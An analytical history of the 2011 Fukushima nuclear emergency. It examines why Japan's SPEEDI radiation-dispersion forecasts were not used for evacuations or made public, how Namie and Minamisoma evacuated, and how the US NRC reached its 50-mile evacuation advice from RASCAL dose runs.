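Under the government's emergency manual, officials at the off-site centre were supposed to draft the evacuation orders. The earthquake had left the centre without power or working communications, so a small group on the fifth floor of the prime minister's office in Tokyo took over. Ministers there questioned TEPCO executives, Nuclear Safety Commission chairman Haruki Madarame and the safety agency's deputy head, Eiji Hiraoka.

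At 20:50 on 11 March, Fukushima's governor, Yuhei Sato, gave the first evacuation order, telling people within two kilometres of the plant to leave. He chose that distance because the prefecture used it in its drills. Half an hour later the national government extended the distance to three kilometres. Its advisers pointed out that the IAEA recommended a zone of about that size for precautionary evacuation, and they considered it sufficient even if TEPCO had to vent a reactor.

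Before dawn, TEPCO had still not managed to vent Unit 1, and the pressure in its containment was abnormally high. As a precaution, the group extended the evacuation zone to ten kilometres, the outer limit of Japan's existing planning zone, despite a view in the room that well-controlled venting would not require a larger zone. After the explosion that afternoon, it extended the zone to 20 kilometres in case other reactors got into trouble. On 14 March, Madarame and other specialists advised Prime Minister Kan to keep the evacuation zone at 20 kilometres and have people between 20 and 30 kilometres away stay indoors. The government issued that order the next morning, after explosions and a fire at other units.

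The table lists these orders alongside the hourly forecasts from the inquiry's final report. The reasons come from the chapter *Response to the nuclear emergency* in the Japanese government's June 2011 report to the IAEA.

| Order | Government's reason | Hourly forecast when it was issued | Hourly forecasts afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:23, 11 March: leave within 3 km, stay indoors from 3 to 10 km | Unit 1 had no cooling | Out to sea | Out to sea all night |
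| 05:44, 12 March: leave within 10 km | Pressure might be rising in the containment | Out to sea | South from 13:00, west from 15:00, north-west to north from 16:00 |
| 18:25, 12 March: leave within 20 km | Explosion at Unit 1, and possible trouble at other reactors | North | Out to sea from 20:00 until the next morning, apart from an hour before dawn |
| 11:00, 15 March: stay indoors from 20 to 30 km | Explosions and a fire at several units | South-west | West to north-west from 13:00 to 02:00, then south to south-east |

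The inquiry made this comparison afterwards, using the full series of hourly maps. At the time, the maps would have shown officials only about two hours beyond the latest run. At 05:44 on 12 March, the current map showed the plume going out to sea and did not show that the wind would turn inland that afternoon. Anyone who relied on it for the whole day might have decided against evacuation.

The forecast was unsafe to rely on even for that morning. At nine o'clock, Fukushima Prefecture measured 14 and 15 µSv per hour in two districts of Namie, with many evacuees nearby, according to the Asahi newspaper's *The Prometheus Trap / Men in Protective Clothing-2*. Chino notes that the air near the plant was almost still, and that SPEEDI performed badly in such conditions. A circle around the plant covered those districts regardless of the wind.

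By 11:00 on 15 March, officials had much more information. The hourly map showed the plume heading south-west, but the two runs delivered before 07:00 had shown it reaching the north-west later in the day. Officials also had good reason to think that a large release was under way, because TEPCO's monitoring car had measured 11,930 µSv per hour near the main gate at 09:00. Nobody knew how long the release would last or how much it would contain. It continued into the night, which mattered because the hourly forecasts around 23:00 showed the plume heading north-west. Readings near the gate at about that time again reached 7,000 to 8,000 µSv per hour.

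About 62,400 people lived in the ring where residents were ordered to stay indoors, and about 78,200 lived in the areas under evacuation orders around the two plants. The indoors order applied to the whole ring, so it covered the north-western part without anyone having to choose a direction. But it stopped at 30 kilometres, and the Nuclear Safety Commission later found high doses beyond that line, in parts of Namie and the village of Iitate.

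### Namie and Minamisoma

Namie's evacuation is the best-known part of the SPEEDI story, but accounts often treat its separate moves as one. The first began on the morning of 12 March, after the order to evacuate within 10 kilometres of the plant. The town moved its offices to Tsushima, a district in its mountainous north-west more than 20 kilometres from the plant. Buses took residents there and to three other districts between 10 and 20 kilometres out. That evening the evacuation order was extended to 20 kilometres, and the people in those three districts had to move again.

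The town had received no guidance from Tokyo. Onishi and Fackler (2011) reported in *The New York Times* that town officials led people north because they expected the winter wind to blow any radioactive material south. Thousands of people spent three nights in Tsushima, where children played outside and some parents prepared rice with water from a mountain stream.

A SPEEDI map could hardly have warned the town against choosing Tsushima. The hourly forecasts that morning showed the plume going out to sea, and Tsushima was beyond the edge of the map. By the time the forecasts showed it turning north-west in the late afternoon, people were already in Tsushima. Chino's comparison of monitoring readings and weather suggests that the wind carried most of the plume out to sea from 13 March until the evening of the 14th. The forecasts that mattered most for Tsushima were those of 15 March.

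That morning the mayor decided, without a government order, to move everyone inland to the city of Nihonmatsu. In its interim report, the inquiry wrote that the route eventually overlapped with the spread of radioactive material, and that many residents took it unknowingly because nobody had published the SPEEDI results. Its final report was more cautious, saying that people who set off at around three in the afternoon "were likely to have followed" routes in the direction the material was spreading. Anyone who left Tsushima before noon would have travelled while the hourly forecasts still pointed south-west. The inquiry's finding does not establish what dose anyone received on the road.

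The same finding applies to people from Minamisoma, a coastal city north of the plant. After the 20-kilometre evacuation order on 12 March, residents of the city's southern part moved to Haramachi, its central district. On 15 March, the government told people between 20 and 30 kilometres from the plant, including those in Haramachi, to stay indoors. The city still began helping anyone who wanted to leave.

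Three main roads led out of the city. One ran south towards Iwaki and passed close to the damaged reactors. People assumed that the earthquake and tsunami had badly damaged the coastal road north to Sendai, so many took the third, which led through Iitate to Kawamata, north-west of the plant. For those who left at about three o'clock, that morning's forecasts could have supported advice to stay indoors until the plume had passed, or to go north if the Sendai road was open. The city had no forecast, so it could not weigh the risk of the Iitate road against the others.

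### The monitoring team sent north-west

Nobody used the hourly maps to plan an evacuation, but local staff used some of them to plan measurements. The prefecture's monitoring centre received one set by email at about 23:00 on 11 March, and its staff consulted it when planning the next morning's measurements. Other agencies set the maps aside because the maps did not show actual doses.

The earthquake and tsunami had put 23 of the prefecture's 24 fixed monitoring posts out of action, and the teams sent out by car ran into broken roads, flat tyres and a shortage of fuel. Urabe argues that the authorities could still have planned their monitoring much better by combining SPEEDI's maps with the readings that TEPCO and the prefecture were already collecting. Dose rates in Minamisoma, for example, had jumped on the evening of 12 March. Urabe suggests that normalcy bias, the tendency to treat signs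 of danger as normal, may have caused part of the delay. But blocked roads and dead telephones explain much of it.

On 15 March a forecast did help decide where to send a monitoring team. According to the science ministry's own investigation, which Chino cites, SPEEDI enabled the authorities to send monitors to the north-west without delay. The ministry was responsible for SPEEDI and had an interest in showing that it had been useful. But its account fits the timing, since the map that reached the off-site centre at 02:32 was made to help decide where to send monitors and pointed to the north-west for that evening.

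The team measured radiation at three places around Namie, roughly 20 kilometres from the plant, between 20:40 and 20:50. The science ministry (MEXT) published the readings at 01:05 the next morning in *Results of Air Dose Rate Monitoring around the Fukushima Dai-ichi and Dai-ni* (2011). The highest was 330 µSv per hour, from a Geiger counter held outside the car. An ionisation chamber gave 240 µSv per hour at the same spot. The ministry at first misidentified the place, and corrected it to the Kawafusa district of Namie in February 2012.

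At a constant 330 µSv per hour, a person outdoors would receive 1 mSv in about three hours, 10 mSv in about 30 hours and 50 mSv in just over six days. Japan's guidelines called for people to stay indoors at 10 mSv and to evacuate at 50 mSv. Dose rates fall as short-lived substances decay, so the real times would have been longer.

The team also took readings inside the car, which were only 9 to 19% lower than those outside. People driving through the area that evening would have had little protection from the radiation around them, although closed windows would have kept out some of the contaminated air.

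The reading confirmed the forecast direction and provided the dose rate that the forecast lacked. It came more than five hours after people left Namie and Minamisoma at around three o'clock. The government did not designate the contaminated areas beyond 20 kilometres for evacuation until 22 April, and then gave residents about a month to leave. The new zone included the rest of Namie, all of Iitate and part of Minamisoma.

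## Why the forecasts did not reach ministers, towns or the public, March to May 2011

From the afternoon of 11 March, SPEEDI's operators at the Nuclear Safety Technology Center sent every hourly map they made to the science ministry, the safety agency's emergency centre in Tokyo, the Nuclear Safety Commission and the Japan Atomic Energy Agency. They also tried to send the maps to the off-site centre and Fukushima Prefecture. In the interim version of *Emergency Response Measures Primarily Implemented outside the Fukushima Dai-ichi Nuclear Power Station*, the government's inquiry traced what happened next. It corrected parts of that account in the final version.

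| Body | Forecasts it had by 16 March | What its staff did with them |
|---|---|---|
| Science ministry | Hourly maps and 38 runs of its own | Shared its runs in its operations centre and passed some to the safety agency and the commission |
| Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency | Hourly maps and 45 runs of its own | Circulated its runs among its emergency teams and sent the first results to the prime minister's office and the off-site centre |
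| Nuclear Safety Commission | Hourly maps and one run of its own | Kept its run for internal discussion |
| Off-site centre | Faxed hourly maps and some runs ordered in Tokyo | Did not use the hourly maps to plan protective actions |
| Prefecture's monitoring centre | One set of hourly maps, late on 11 March | Planned the next morning's measurements |
| Prefecture's disaster headquarters | 86 emails, starting late on 12 March | Lost 65 of them |
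| Prime minister's office | The safety agency's first results, early on 12 March | Kept them as reference material |

### The off-site centre

Under the emergency manual, the maps should have reached the towns through the off-site centre, where town officials were supposed to join the discussions. The earthquake had cut the centre's data line, so the Technology Center faxed the maps over a satellite telephone. But Okuma was the only surrounding town that sent anyone to the centre. Most of the others were too busy looking after people displaced by the earthquake and tsunami.

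The off-site centre was about five kilometres from the plant. The evacuation order issued at dawn on 12 March covered it, and its staff never held the press conference they had planned. The building had no air filters, although another ministry had recommended such measures in 2009. Rising radiation forced the staff out on 14 March, and the local headquarters moved to the prefectural office the next day.

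The local headquarters did not know whether it had the power to give orders. The law allowed the prime minister to delegate that power, and the safety agency had drafted the notice to do so, but nobody raised it at the first meeting of the national headquarters and the government never issued it. In its interim conclusions, *Observations and Proposals Regarding Problems Identified through Investigations and Inquiries to Date* (2011), the inquiry recorded that local staff asked Tokyo about this many times without getting a clear answer. In the end they acted as if they had the authority.

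Tokyo also had no reliable way to contact the towns directly. Most towns learned of the evacuation orders from television and other media. Even if an official in Tokyo had decided on 12 March to send maps to Namie, getting them there would have been hard.

### Inside the prime minister's office

The first forecast map reached the prime minister's office about four hours before the order to evacuate within ten kilometres. The safety agency had asked for a forecast of a release from Unit 1 and received it just after 1:30 a.m. on 12 March. Its officials passed the forecast to the Cabinet Secretariat, the prime minister's administrative staff, with a note that it had low reliability because the release figures were assumed. The staff tried to share it with officials from other ministries in the crisis management centre in the basement. Neither the staff nor the safety agency reported it to Prime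 Minister Kan.

When the map arrived, many of the ministers were a short walk from the staff who had it. Until the evening of 12 March, the ministers met mainly in a room on the crisis centre's mezzanine, below ground. Kan, whose office was on the fifth floor, worked mostly upstairs from the middle of the first night, but many of the others stayed below. Many accounts say the map did not reach ministers because of the distance between the basement and the fifth floor, where the inquiry's interim report placed their discussions from the first evening. The final report corrected the location in *Emergency Responses Required and Taken by Governments and Other Bodies*.

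Information about the reactors did reach the mezzanine and the fifth floor from the crisis centre. This suggests that the map went no further because the people holding it thought ministers did not need it, and the agency's note gave them a reason to think so.

That evening the group moved from the crisis centre to a room next to the prime minister's office, because mobile phones did not work in the centre and it took time to go up and report to Kan. From then on, the group decided on evacuation zones five floors above the officials who were supposed to coordinate the ministries. Those officials did not fully understand what the group was discussing or why.

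The science ministry, which was responsible for SPEEDI, had sent senior staff to the basement, but the inquiry found no sign that any were stationed on the fifth floor. Nobody from the ministry was there to explain what a unit-release map could show. However, Madarame, who chaired the Nuclear Safety Commission, and senior officials of the safety agency took part in the discussions. Both organisations were receiving the hourly maps, and the agency was ordering its own runs throughout these days. The ministry's absence therefore does not explain why nobody mentioned SPEEDI, though it can explain why the group had no expert on the system.

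### A run with 10¹⁸ becquerels of iodine

The public first heard about the maps through journalists, who urged the science ministry at a press conference on 15 March to release SPEEDI's predictions. Officials then used results from SPEEDI and WSPEEDI, a version that covers wider regions, to brief the ministry's three political leaders: the minister, the vice minister and the parliamentary secretary. Both runs assumed that all the radioactive material escaped at once, including 10¹⁸ Bq of iodine and 10¹⁹ Bq of noble gases.

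The extreme run showed highly radioactive clouds moving over Tohoku, the region that the earthquake and tsunami had just devastated, but nothing like this had happened. Another run, which the Technology Center had emailed to the prefecture two days earlier, assumed that Unit 3 released 6.6 × 10¹⁴ Bq of iodine over one hour. The extreme run assumed about 1,500 times as much. If all the iodine were iodine-131 vapour, the thyroid dose in the town in the plume example, 10 kilometres downwind, would be about 125 mSv from the smaller release and about 190,000 mSv from the larger one.

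The three leaders made no decision about publication that day. The ministry's officials had chosen the extreme run for their briefing, and the inquiry observed that anyone releasing it would have had to explain in depth how it was made. The hourly maps would have been easier to explain, because officials could have presented them as forecasts of direction only.

The inquiry's interim report stated, based on one attendee's testimony, that someone at the briefing had warned that publishing the predictions could cause "unnecessary confusion". After the report came out, other attendees effectively denied this. The inquiry could no longer establish whether anyone had made the remark, so it deleted the passage from its final report. Accounts that still quote the remark as fact rely on the deleted passage.

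### The meeting of 16 March

That evening, the ministry's monitoring team measured 330 µSv per hour in Namie. Ministry officials realised they might have to explain how dangerous this was and whether people needed to leave, and doubted they could without data from the plant. Overnight, Vice Minister Kan Suzuki consulted Tetsuro Fukuyama, a deputy chief cabinet secretary, and they decided to ask for a meeting to settle who was responsible for what.

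The meeting began at about eight in the morning in the crisis centre. Chief Cabinet Secretary Yukio Edano, the government's main spokesman, chaired it. He had been concerned for some time that the ministry, police, armed forces and power companies were not pooling their radiation readings. He told the science ministry to collect and publish readings from the land more than 20 kilometres from the plant, the Nuclear Safety Commission to evaluate them, and the government's nuclear emergency headquarters to act on the evaluation.

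Nobody at the meeting mentioned SPEEDI, although Suzuki, the commission member Shizuyo Kusumi and an official attached to the safety agency were all there, and their three organisations had been receiving its maps for days.

Later that day, Suzuki told the ministry's other political leaders that since the commission would now evaluate the data, it should also run SPEEDI and publish the results. They agreed. The ministry informed the commission orally and sent over the two SPEEDI operators who had been working in the ministry's operations centre. It later told the inquiry that the leaders' discussion was a consultation, not a formal meeting.

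The ministry believed that it had handed over responsibility for publishing the results. The commission thought it could now order calculations without going through the ministry, and began doing so, but did not believe it had taken over the system. The inquiry counted this misunderstanding among the reasons why the results came out late.

The new division of work soon failed in another way. American aircraft surveyed the area around the plant from 17 to 20 March, and Japan's foreign ministry passed the resulting maps to the safety agency and the science ministry. The commission was supposed to evaluate such data, but the foreign ministry did not send it the maps until the science ministry asked on 21 March. The maps showed measurements, so nobody could object that they rested on an assumed release.

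### The commission's dose estimate and the thyroid survey

On 17 March the commission's vice chairman, Yutaka Kukita, ordered staff to use SPEEDI to try to estimate how much radioactive material had been released. They scaled a forecast for a one-unit release to match measurements, a method Livermore's scientists had planned for in the 1970s. The commission used dust samples as well as dose rates, but it had few usable measurements.

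The result came at about 9 a.m. on 23 March. It was an estimate of the thyroid dose an infant would accumulate between 11 and 24 March. In some areas outside the evacuation zone, to the north-west and south of the plant, the estimate exceeded 100 mSv, Japan's threshold at the time for giving out stable iodine.

Madarame and Kusumi took the result to the prime minister's office. Kan met with advisers, including the radiation specialists Toshiso Kosako and Kazuo Sakai. They noted that the calculation assumed an infant outdoors 24 hours a day, and so overestimated the dose. They decided to have children's thyroids measured rather than extend the evacuation zone immediately. On instructions from the prime minister's office, the commission published its estimate at about nine that evening. It was the first SPEEDI result the Japanese government made public, 12 days after the system began its emergency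 runs.

On 25 March, the commission asked for a survey of children aged 1 to 15. The local headquarters measured children in Iwaki on 26 and 27 March, in Kawamata from 28 to 30 March and in Iitate on 30 March. None exceeded the screening level of 0.2 µSv per hour, which corresponded to a thyroid dose of 100 mSv in an infant.

The survey supports the advisers' view that the estimate was too high for the children measured. But the teams did not work in Namie or Minamisoma, where many evacuees had set out. Iodine-131 also loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so if a child inhaled it on 15 March, only about a third would have remained by 28 March, even if the body had excreted none. Any dose estimated from such a reading therefore depends on the assumed date of intake.

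### From partial to full publication

Publishing this one estimate did not lead the government to publish the rest. On 24 March, the science ministry was dealing with a request for SPEEDI results under Japan's freedom of information law. Over the next three weeks, the ministry, the safety agency and the commission worked out a policy, consulting Fukuyama and the government's crisis management chief, Tetsuro Ito. By mid-April they had almost agreed to treat the results in three ways:

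- They would disclose the hourly unit-release maps.
- They would disclose doses calculated back from measurements once the commission judged them reliable enough.
- They would withhold runs in which officials had assumed the size of the release, because these would confuse people.

Under this policy, the government would have withheld the runs its agencies had ordered during the worst days of the accident. It did not publish the hourly maps promptly either, although officials did not object to disclosing them. In late April, the commission's back-calculated doses were still the only public SPEEDI results.

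The Japan Meteorological Agency had already published a very similar forecast on 5 April, on Edano's instructions. It had calculated the spread of iodine-131 for the IAEA, assuming a total release of 1 Bq. After publishing it, the government could hardly argue that forecasts without real doses were unsuitable for the public.

In late April, newspapers and broadcasters reported that the government was withholding SPEEDI results. On 25 April, the three agencies asked Edano to approve releasing some of the results under their policy. Edano told the agencies to release everything. Goshi Hosono, a special adviser to the prime minister, announced the decision that day, and the agencies had put the results on their websites by 3 May.

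American officials had been receiving the hourly maps for at least five weeks by then. According to emails in the files of the NRC (2011), the Technology Center sent out its midnight maps of wind, iodine concentration and dose rate at 00:31 on 21 March, Japan time, and the US embassy in Tokyo forwarded them two minutes later. Other messages went through the US Department of Energy to the NRC and to Livermore's forecasting centre. One set of maps took 40 minutes to get from the Technology Center to the NRC, and another took 19 hours.

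These were the same kind of maps that officials in Tokyo had set aside. The American recipients were specialists who could combine the maps with their own models, so they did not need the same explanation as the public. But the emails show that the government could send out the maps minutes after they were finished, while people in Fukushima still had no access to them.

### The prefecture's lost emails

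Fukushima Prefecture also had maps that it did not pass on. In May 2011, its officials told the prefectural assembly that the first forecasts to reach its disaster headquarters had come by fax at 10:37 on 13 March. These covered 03:00 on 12 March to 08:00 on 13 March, so they were already out of date. Four days after the officials spoke, the science minister told parliament that the Technology Center had been emailing maps to the headquarters since 12 March.

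The minister was right. Fukushima Prefecture's *福島第一原子力発電所事故発生当初の電子メールによるSPEEDI試算結果の取扱い状況の確認結果* (2012), a review of how its staff had handled the emails, reconstructed the events from server logs and interviews. The monitoring centre received its maps at 23:48 on 11 March. Its staff printed them, showed them to the director and gave them to a safety agency official in the building, but did not send them to the prefecture's disaster headquarters because they thought the maps were meant for the joint council at the off-site centre.

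The headquarters asked for its own maps late on 12 March. By 09:45 on 16 March it had received 86 emails. Staff opened 83 of them and viewed or saved the attachments of 72. Only 21 sets of results survived, on a memory stick or on paper. The other 65 disappeared. Staff had viewed or saved 51 of these, but the headquarters as a whole never saw any of the 65.

The review gave three probable reasons. No rules covered forecasts sent directly to the prefecture, because the national government was supposed to use them at the off-site centre. The chain of command was unclear in the first days, and managers gave no proper instructions. The two employees who received most of the emails deleted older ones to make room for new ones, assuming they could get the forecasts again once the system was working.

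That assumption was reasonable for an archive, but an hourly forecast is useful only for a short time. The routine maps extended only two hours ahead, and the server log shows that they arrived 27 minutes to almost two hours after each run started. One wider map covered the afternoon of 12 March, when the forecast plume turned inland, but it arrived only at 17:02 on 13 March.

The emails of 15 March mattered most, because that afternoon's forecasts showed radioactive material moving towards the roads that evacuees from Namie and Minamisoma were taking. The forecast for 14:00 reached the prefecture at 14:37, and some of the evacuees set out at about 15:00. Somebody viewed or saved the map, though the review does not establish when, and nobody forwarded it. Warning these evacuees before they left would have required an employee who understood the map, a manager willing to act on it and a working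 line to the towns, none of which the prefecture had arranged.

### How well the officials' explanations hold up

The ministers plausibly did not use the SPEEDI forecasts because they did not know about them. Cabinet Secretariat staff did not show Kan the first map, and there is no sign that anyone mentioned SPEEDI when ministers were discussing the evacuation zones. But the ministry, the safety agency and the commission knew about the system, and between them ordered 84 runs in the first days. The inquiry concluded that it did not occur to their staff that the maps could help with evacuation when the release was unknown.

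Most of the organisations told the inquiry that they had set the hourly maps aside because the maps did not show real doses. The maps were made without a release figure, so they were unsuitable for deciding whether a town needed to evacuate. Officials could still have used the wind direction, as the monitoring centre's staff did on the first night. They also distrusted the runs that did show doses, because somebody had assumed the size of the release. SPEEDI therefore could not have produced a forecast that met their standard until the commission estimated the release on 23 March.

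The emergency manual made the local headquarters or the safety agency responsible for telling the public, but nobody had settled in advance who would take over if the local headquarters stopped functioning. In the inquiry's view, the national headquarters or the safety agency should have stepped in, and the science ministry should have advised them on how to use SPEEDI.

The science ministry published its own review on 27 July 2012. According to the Asahi Shimbun's *Science ministry admits failings in handling of SPEEDI data*, the ministry argued that it had followed the disaster plan by ordering forecasts and sending them to the relevant agencies. It said the government had no plan for using forecasts that were not based on real measurements, and that their reliability was in doubt. It conceded that it should have considered briefing other parts of the government in the first days. The ministry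 was right that nobody had planned how to publish such forecasts, but the commission's 2008 guideline had told officials to use unit-release maps to plan monitoring.

The evidence that officials feared panic is stronger for April than for March. The inquiry withdrew the disputed remark from the 15 March briefing, but when officials drafted a policy in April, they gave public confusion as the reason for withholding the assumed runs. The same worry had led regulators to oppose new evacuation rules in 2006 and a realistic drill in 2010. Researchers have since tested whether people would have been confused.

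It is harder to show that officials were protecting themselves. The science ministry tried to hand SPEEDI to the commission one day after journalists asked for its results, which looks like an attempt to avoid a difficult decision. But the ministry had also just found a dangerous dose rate that it did not feel able to interpret, and it sent the system's operators to the commission as well as handing over responsibility. The prefecture's behaviour after the emergency is harder to excuse. By 26 May 2011, the head of its disaster secretariat and the deputy knew that the server held records of the emails and that the science minister had contradicted their account. They put off a detailed investigation, saying they had too much work, and the prefecture did not publish its findings until 20 April 2012.

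## Foreign forecasts of the same accident and the American 50-mile recommendation

For the first few days of the accident, the US government told Americans in Japan to follow the Japanese authorities' advice. In a press release of 13 March 2011, the NRC described Japan's measures as consistent with what the United States would do. The agency said the same about two days later, after Japan had told people between 20 and 30 kilometres from the plant to stay indoors. Then on 16 March the NRC recommended that Americans within 50 miles (80 kilometres) of the plant leave, a radius four times that of Japan's evacuation zone.

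The recommendation was accompanied by two sets of dose calculations that NRC staff had made with RASCAL, a program that estimates a source term from a description of the damaged reactor and then projects doses downwind. Randy Sullivan, who directed the NRC's protective measures team, explained the choice of RASCAL three weeks later to the agency's independent safety advisers, in a meeting transcribed as *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (2011). RASCAL was quick, whereas Livermore's centre, which made the US government's official plume forecasts, took many hours to produce each one.

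### The two RASCAL runs

Senator Jim Webb asked the NRC in April 2011 what it had assumed. The agency's chairman, Gregory Jaczko, replied in June and enclosed the NRC's printouts.

The first run, at 2:51 a.m. on 15 March in Washington (mid-afternoon in Japan), covered only Unit 2. The second, almost a day later, covered damage at three units. RASCAL could handle only one source at a time, so the staff entered all three as one enlarged Unit 2. They multiplied its power by 1.6 to account for 30% of the core in Unit 2, 30% of the core in Unit 3 and a full core's worth of fuel in Unit 4's storage pool.

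| Input | First run | Second run | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor shutdown | 14:46, 11 March | 14:46, 11 March | Observed for Units 2 and 3 |
| Fuel damage | All of Unit 2's core | 30% of two cores and all the fuel in Unit 4's pool | Assumed |
| Containment | Total failure, no filtering | Total failure, no filtering | Assumed |
| Release begins (Japan time) | Midnight, start of 15 March | 19:50, 16 March | Assumed |
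| Duration | 10 hours | 15 hours | Assumed |
| Release height | 10 metres | 10 metres | Assumed |
| Weather during the release | Light winds, some rain | Stronger winds, dry | Forecast |
| Iodine-131 released | 7.0 × 10¹⁷ Bq | 9.6 × 10¹⁷ Bq | Computed from the assumptions |

Jaczko's letter described the weather data as "Actual Observations", the heading on the printouts. But the hourly lists under that heading mark everything after 20:00 on 14 March as forecast, and both assumed releases began after that. The only observations in the runs were of the weather before the assumed releases and of basic facts about the plant. Sullivan told the committee that his team had no readings of what was leaving the plant and no analysis of a plume.

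RASCAL reports the highest dose at each distance, in whatever direction it occurs. These are the whole-body and thyroid doses, converted from rem to millisieverts:

| Distance | Whole body, first run | Whole body, second run | Thyroid, first run | Thyroid, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 miles | 950 mSv | 140 mSv | 5,100 mSv | 750 mSv |
| 20 miles | 630 mSv | 130 mSv | 2,700 mSv | 700 mSv |
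| 30 miles | 370 mSv | 110 mSv | 1,300 mSv | 520 mSv |
| 50 miles | 81 mSv | 99 mSv | 230 mSv | 480 mSv |
| US threshold for action | 10 mSv | 10 mSv | 50 mSv | 50 mSv |

RASCAL's plume projections stop at 50 miles, where the projected doses were still roughly five to ten times the American thresholds. If the NRC had believed the runs' assumptions and applied its criteria strictly, it would have needed another program to find out how much farther people should go.

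The wind data also make it hard to read the runs as forecasts. In the first run, the wind carried the plume between south-south-east and south-west, and the assumed release ended almost six hours before the time on the printout. In the second, the wind blew from the west-north-west or north-west for nearly the whole 15 hours, so the plume would have gone out over the Pacific, and the dose of 99 mSv at 50 miles would have been over open sea. A 50-mile circle on land made sense only as a precaution in case a release of that size coincided with a different wind.

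### The fuel pool at Unit 4

The NRC already had the first run while it was publicly supporting Japan's zones, so the doses alone do not explain why it changed its advice. By the morning of 16 March, its staff had also become very worried about the spent fuel pools, where water cools the used fuel.

Unit 4 had been closed for maintenance since November, and its entire core was in the spent fuel pool. An explosion wrecked the building on 15 March. Hydrogen was the likely cause, and since there was no fuel in the reactor, the NRC concluded that the pool must have lost its water and the fuel in it had overheated and produced the gas. Jaczko told Congress that the agency believed "there is no water in the spent fuel pool" (CNN, 2011). The inference was reasonable, but the hydrogen had come from Unit 3 through shared exhaust pipes.

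There was evidence at the time that the pool was not dry. NRC call transcripts, as reported in the Japan Disasters Digital Archive, show American officials repeatedly asking Shunsuke Kondo, chairman of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission, about the pool, but Kondo never said that the fuel was exposed. *Focus on food, water, shelter*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, cited a reported pool temperature of about 84°C on the morning of 15 March and calculated that the water would need at least another day to start boiling. This ruled out the pool having boiled dry, but not the water having leaked through cracks caused by the explosion. In June, according to a news report quoted in Atomic Insights' *NRC Professional Staff Brief*, new video showed that the pool had probably never gone dry.

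Sullivan added that his team had pictured an American pool, which would have held much more fuel, and had not known that anyone was trying to keep the Japanese pools filled.

The pool assumption also distorted the second run. RASCAL treated the fuel as though it had come out of a working reactor on 11 March, when the other units shut down. Unit 4's fuel had been cooling for more than three months, and its iodine-131 had fallen to about a ten-thousandth of the original amount. The release figures on the printouts confirm that the staff gave the old fuel a fresh core's iodine. Caesium-137, which barely decays over a few months, is 1.6 times as high in the second run as in the first. Iodine-131 is 1.37 times as high, which is what a 1.6-fold increase becomes after about two more days of decay.

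However, removing the pool from the run would not have brought the doses below the thresholds. The two damaged reactors accounted for 0.6 of the 1.6 cores, so the remaining dose at 50 miles would have been about 37 mSv to the whole body and 180 mSv to the thyroid. The assumption that the containments had failed completely affected the calculated doses more than the belief about the pool did. That belief seems to have influenced the decision-makers more, because it suggested that a very large release might already have started.

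### How a report became a fact

The qualifications about the pool disappeared within hours. On the morning of 16 March, the White House science adviser, John Holdren, emailed colleagues a summary of an NRC update, which the State Department released in 2016. In his *Synopsis of what is new to cause increased concern*, he wrote that a total loss of water at Unit 4 "has been reported" and that the fuel's metal casing was reportedly burning at Units 3 and 4. Jaczko told Congress that the NRC "believed" there was no water in the pool. CNN's host then told viewers, without that qualification, that the pool had no water and that the fuel rods were therefore exposed.

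The text of the NRC's press release likewise did not explain that the staff had assumed the damage used in the RASCAL calculations. It gave the thresholds and said that the attached calculations supported the NRC's recommendation. Each attached printout described the plant as "hypothetical" and warned that the results might not represent an actual release. Michael Corradini, a member of the advisory committee, complained that the attachment had an output but no input, and could not understand why several damaged units produced lower doses than one. The doses were lower because the second run assumed more radioactive decay and a stronger wind, which nobody could have learned from the press release.

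### The defence and the criticism

Jaczko told Webb that the recommendation was prudent given the best information available. The NRC had had limited communication with knowledgeable Japanese officials and could not tell how bad conditions at the plant were. American emergency plans allow officials to extend the usual ten-mile zone. In recorded NRC calls reported by The Japan Times (2012), the agency's operations chief, Bill Borchardt, said it would choose the same 50-mile distance for a similar accident in the United States. The head of the US naval reactor programme agreed.

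Dave Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists and a frequent critic of the NRC, argued in *To Flee or Not to Flee, That Was the Question* (2011) that Jaczko had used the right standard by acting once there was no reasonable assurance that people were safe. In 2001, by contrast, NRC managers had let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio keep running against their staff's advice, and later said they would have needed "absolute proof" of danger to close it. The comparison is imperfect because evacuating a hospital as a precaution can kill patients, while closing a reactor mostly costs money.

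The advisory committee was more critical. Corradini suggested to Sullivan that the NRC had done "a what-if calculation", and Sullivan agreed. Members asked who had reviewed it and whether anyone had compared it with Japanese calculations before publishing it. The staff could not name a reviewer. Corradini also asked how Americans would have reacted in 1979 if Japan had told its citizens to move 50 miles away from Harrisburg because of a hypothetical calculation, and Bill Ruland, a senior NRC manager, could not answer.

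Sullivan called the 50-mile advice "conservative and prudent". Minutes later, Ruland undercut that part of the agency's defence by telling the committee that there was "no such thing as conservative or non-conservative" in emergency planning, because planners try to get the recommendation right.

The claim that the NRC followed American practice is only partly convincing. The NRC applied American dose thresholds, but in an American accident the plant's operator or the state would have made the recommendation, local or state officials would have decided, and the NRC would have checked the advice with its own calculations. Sullivan also expected that much better measurements would have been available.

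In some accounts, measurements played a larger part in the decision. *Mobilizing Nuclear Bias* (2014), a study based on interviews with diplomats, officers and nuclear specialists, links the American decision to depart from Japan's zones to US military readings well above TEPCO's assessments. Those readings may have made officials more willing to distrust reassurance from Tokyo. According to Sullivan, however, the NRC used none of them in its published calculations.

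### What instruments found

American ground and air teams soon provided the missing data. Their monitoring began the day after the NRC's recommendation, according to Government Executive's *Japanese radiation levels could have triggered larger evacuation area under U.S. guidelines* (2011). Steven Aoki, who managed the data from the Department of Energy's team at the time, recalls in *The Foreign Service Journal* (2026) that more than 100 survey flights mapped a main band of contamination stretching about 80 kilometres to the north-west. The more densely populated coast had received much less.

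Although the band was about as long as the NRC's radius, RASCAL had not predicted it. Neither run sent a plume north-west, and the doses at that distance were far lower than projected. RASCAL gives the dose from contaminated ground over the first four days, which can be divided by 96 hours to get an average rate to compare with readings.

| Place | First run | Second run | Reading on 15 March |
|---|---|---|---|
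| Kawafusa in Namie, about 20 km north-west | 2,900 to 4,900 µSv per hour | 430 to 460 µSv per hour | Up to 330 µSv per hour |
| Fukushima City, about 60 km north-west | 1,400 µSv per hour | 280 µSv per hour | About 24 µSv per hour at its peak |

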